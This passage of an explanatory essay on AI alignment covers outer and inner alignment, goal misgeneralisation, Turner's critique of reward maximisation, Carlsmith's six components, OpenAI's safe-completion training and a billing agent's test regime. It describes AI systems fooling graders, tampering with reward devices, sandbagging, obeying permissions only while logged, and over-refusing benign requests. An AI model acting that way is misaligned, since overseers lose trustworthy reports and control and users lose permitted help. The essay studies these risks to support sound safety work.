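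| The reward describes a good goal | The model has that goal | Yes | Yes |
| People can grade every training situation that the model can understand | The model's decisions after release are always at least adequate | No, since the screen would fool the trainer | Yes, if wanting coins never leads to disaster |

The robot does what its trainer wanted, but it fails on both counts in the first row. A developer who says her method "solves inner alignment" therefore has to specify which sense she means.

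Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the term "goal misgeneralisation", which avoids some of this confusion. It means that a program competently pursues a goal that led to good results in training but leads to bad ones in new situations, even though the designer specified the task correctly. The green-door model is an example whether it searches for a route or follows habits, so a tester can look for the failure without knowing how the model works.

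### Turner's criticism

Turner objects to the strategy of writing an objective that captures what people want and then making a system care only about that objective. He thinks this turns one hard problem into two harder ones.

The first is to write an objective that is safe to maximise. Suppose a developer wants diamonds and rewards plans according to how many diamonds an expert expects them to produce. A system that tries only to maximise this score will look for a plan that fools the expert, even if it produces no diamonds, and a very capable system will probably find one. Turner is 95% confident that any such objective has inputs that score well for irrelevant reasons.

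He also argues that an objective of this kind can't be perfect, because some physical device has to produce the score and the system could tamper with it. Penalties for tampering don't help if the system adds up its score over a long time. Suppose the penalty is 100 points a step, and the system needs ten steps to disable it. If the system then gains an extra 10 points a step for 990 steps, it loses 1,000 points and gains 9,900.

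The second problem is to make the system care about that objective and nothing else. Turner doubts that this is possible or necessary, because people care about many things at once. He compares a reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. Lifting its paws isn't her goal, but the treat helps the dog learn to stand.

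He cites the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends. The soldier isn't maximising his brain's reward signals, although those signals helped to form his loyalty. On this view, human values are inner alignment failures, and a developer who insists on avoiding such failures rules out the only process known to have produced human values.

Turner guesses that this is only about one bit of evidence against the usual approach, enough to lower confidence in it from 50% to 33%. Even that may overstate the evidence, because the same process also produces cruel people. It shows that good values can arise without a perfect objective, but not that a developer can rely on getting them.

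Paul Christiano, whose description of the two-step strategy Turner was criticising, replied that the reward only has to track what people want closely enough, in situations the system can reach, that the system can't predict where the two differ. Hubinger accepted that the trainer with the gold coins needn't worry in principle about the fake video if the robot really does want coins. But he thought she should worry in practice, because she would need more rewards to rule out a robot that also likes silver coins, and possibly to discourage deception.

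Rohin Shah considers the older picture, in which training produces a system that gets a high reward, a useful approximation, like Newtonian mechanics, as long as people remember where it fails. Turner agrees that it works for chess, where a program can easily check who has won.

Turner seems right that a developer doesn't need a perfect objective. But if her rewards shape a system only indirectly, she may have less control over the result, so alignment isn't necessarily easier than people thought. She should still ask what her objective rewards by mistake, because those mistakes also shape the system. If the answer to either alignment question is "no", she has reason to ask how the method could work anyway, and a training story is a good place to write down her explanation.

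### Carlsmith's six components

Before publishing the standards described earlier, Carlsmith wrote notes that divide any AI safety goal into six components. His approach differs from Hubinger's mainly in describing the result a developer wants and leaving open how she gets it.

| Component | What the developer specifies | His answer for "solving alignment" | Nearest of Hubinger's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
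| Capability profile | What the system can do | Plan over long periods, with vastly superhuman abilities | Performance competitiveness |
| Safety properties | What it must not do | Take part in a bad AI takeover | Outer and inner alignment together |
| Elicitation | What work people can get it to do | Enough to help provide the main benefits of superintelligence | Performance competitiveness |
| Competitiveness | How the method compares with rival ones | Good enough that nobody causes a takeover by building something less safe | Training competitiveness |
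| Verification | How confident she wants to be of all this | None strictly needed | None |
| Scaling | How confident she wants to be that it works on stronger models | None strictly needed | None |

On this list, a system can meet the safety goal without sharing anyone's values, for instance if people control it well. Carlsmith also separates what a system can do from what people can get it to do. A model might be able to help with alignment research but do it badly on purpose. A developer who looked only at its abilities would then overestimate its usefulness.

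He accepts some alignment tax, such as a system that runs 10% slower, but how much he accepts depends on the competition. A developer can use a method with a large tax if every rival is equally careful, but even a small tax may be too much if a single reckless rival is close behind.

As with the scope definition, a system can qualify without anyone verifying that it does, but an operator deciding whether to release an agent needs evidence. Carlsmith distinguishes checking a system's output from checking the process that produced it. The 3,000-run test checks output. A training rationale gives people a process to check, which matters more as the output gets harder to judge.

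### Assessing safe-completion training

OpenAI's safe-completion training, which rewards safe help instead of refusals, is a good test case for the questions because OpenAI has published results and used the method in GPT-5.

On outer alignment, the objective is clearly better than one that rewards refusal, because a model that refuses everything no longer gets the best score. But the best score still goes to replies that a grader considers safe and helpful, so a model could get it by helping with every innocent-looking step of a dangerous project. Nobody has shown that people would like a model that pursued this objective as hard as possible.

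GPT-5's high scores on Deniz and colleagues' benchmark, which OpenAI didn't write, suggest that the good behaviour it learned in training extends to many new requests. But a model whose goal is to prevent harm and one whose goal is to please a grader would give mostly the same replies, so we can't tell from these scores which one OpenAI has built. To find out, a tester would need cases where they know the grader is wrong.

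OpenAI used the method for a flagship model, so the company could evidently afford it. That doesn't show how much the method added to the cost of training, or whether a smaller company could afford it.

The evidence on performance is the strongest. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 improved on o3 in both helpfulness and safety, so the tax may have been negative compared with the older method. Some tax remains, because GPT-5 failed to answer 7.2% of the benign requests on the benchmark. If 2% of a customer's requests look as suspicious as those, the model will fail to answer about one in 700 of all their requests. The true figure is probably lower, because the benchmark overstates such failures.

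| Question | Supported by evidence | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | The objective no longer favours refusing everything | A model that maximised it would be safe |
| Inner alignment | Good behaviour extends to many new requests | The model's goal is to avoid harm |
| Training competitiveness | OpenAI could afford it | Other developers could, and the extra cost is small |
| Performance competitiveness | GPT-5 was more helpful than o3 | The same holds for much more capable systems |

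We can add little with certainty by applying Carlsmith's last two components. The results are evidence about replies to single requests and don't show that the method would keep a stronger model within its permissions during a long task.

### What the scope definition leaves out

Suppose a developer trains the billing agent with a reward for each run in which it completes the task and reviewers flag no overstep. The agent then passes the whole version 10 test. Asking about outer alignment gives her a reason to doubt that the training worked, because an agent also earns the reward when reviewers miss its oversteps. Similar reviewers marking the test will probably miss the same ones.

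She could have noticed this before training began. One remedy is to test the agent with different checks from those used in training, and never to train it on the verdicts of the people who mark the test.

The inner alignment question also raises the possibility that the agent has learned to obey its permissions only while somebody keeps a log. Version 10 covers only runs with a log, so it doesn't distinguish this agent from one that would obey without one. The difference would matter if the logging software failed.

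Version 10 also doesn't account for the time its test takes. On the earlier estimates, each test takes 51 working days of reviewers' time and up to 6,000 hours of agent time, and the operator has to repeat it at least every six months. If the agent saves her less than the tests require, she will either do without the agent or skip the test. A competitor who never adopted the definition won't have to spend any of this time.

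These points are objections to particular training methods, or to using the definition for an agent that does too little work to justify the test, so none of them requires a change to version 10. Hubinger's first question is whether people would like the resulting model. Version 10 makes that question more precise for the billing agent by specifying most of what people would have to like about it.
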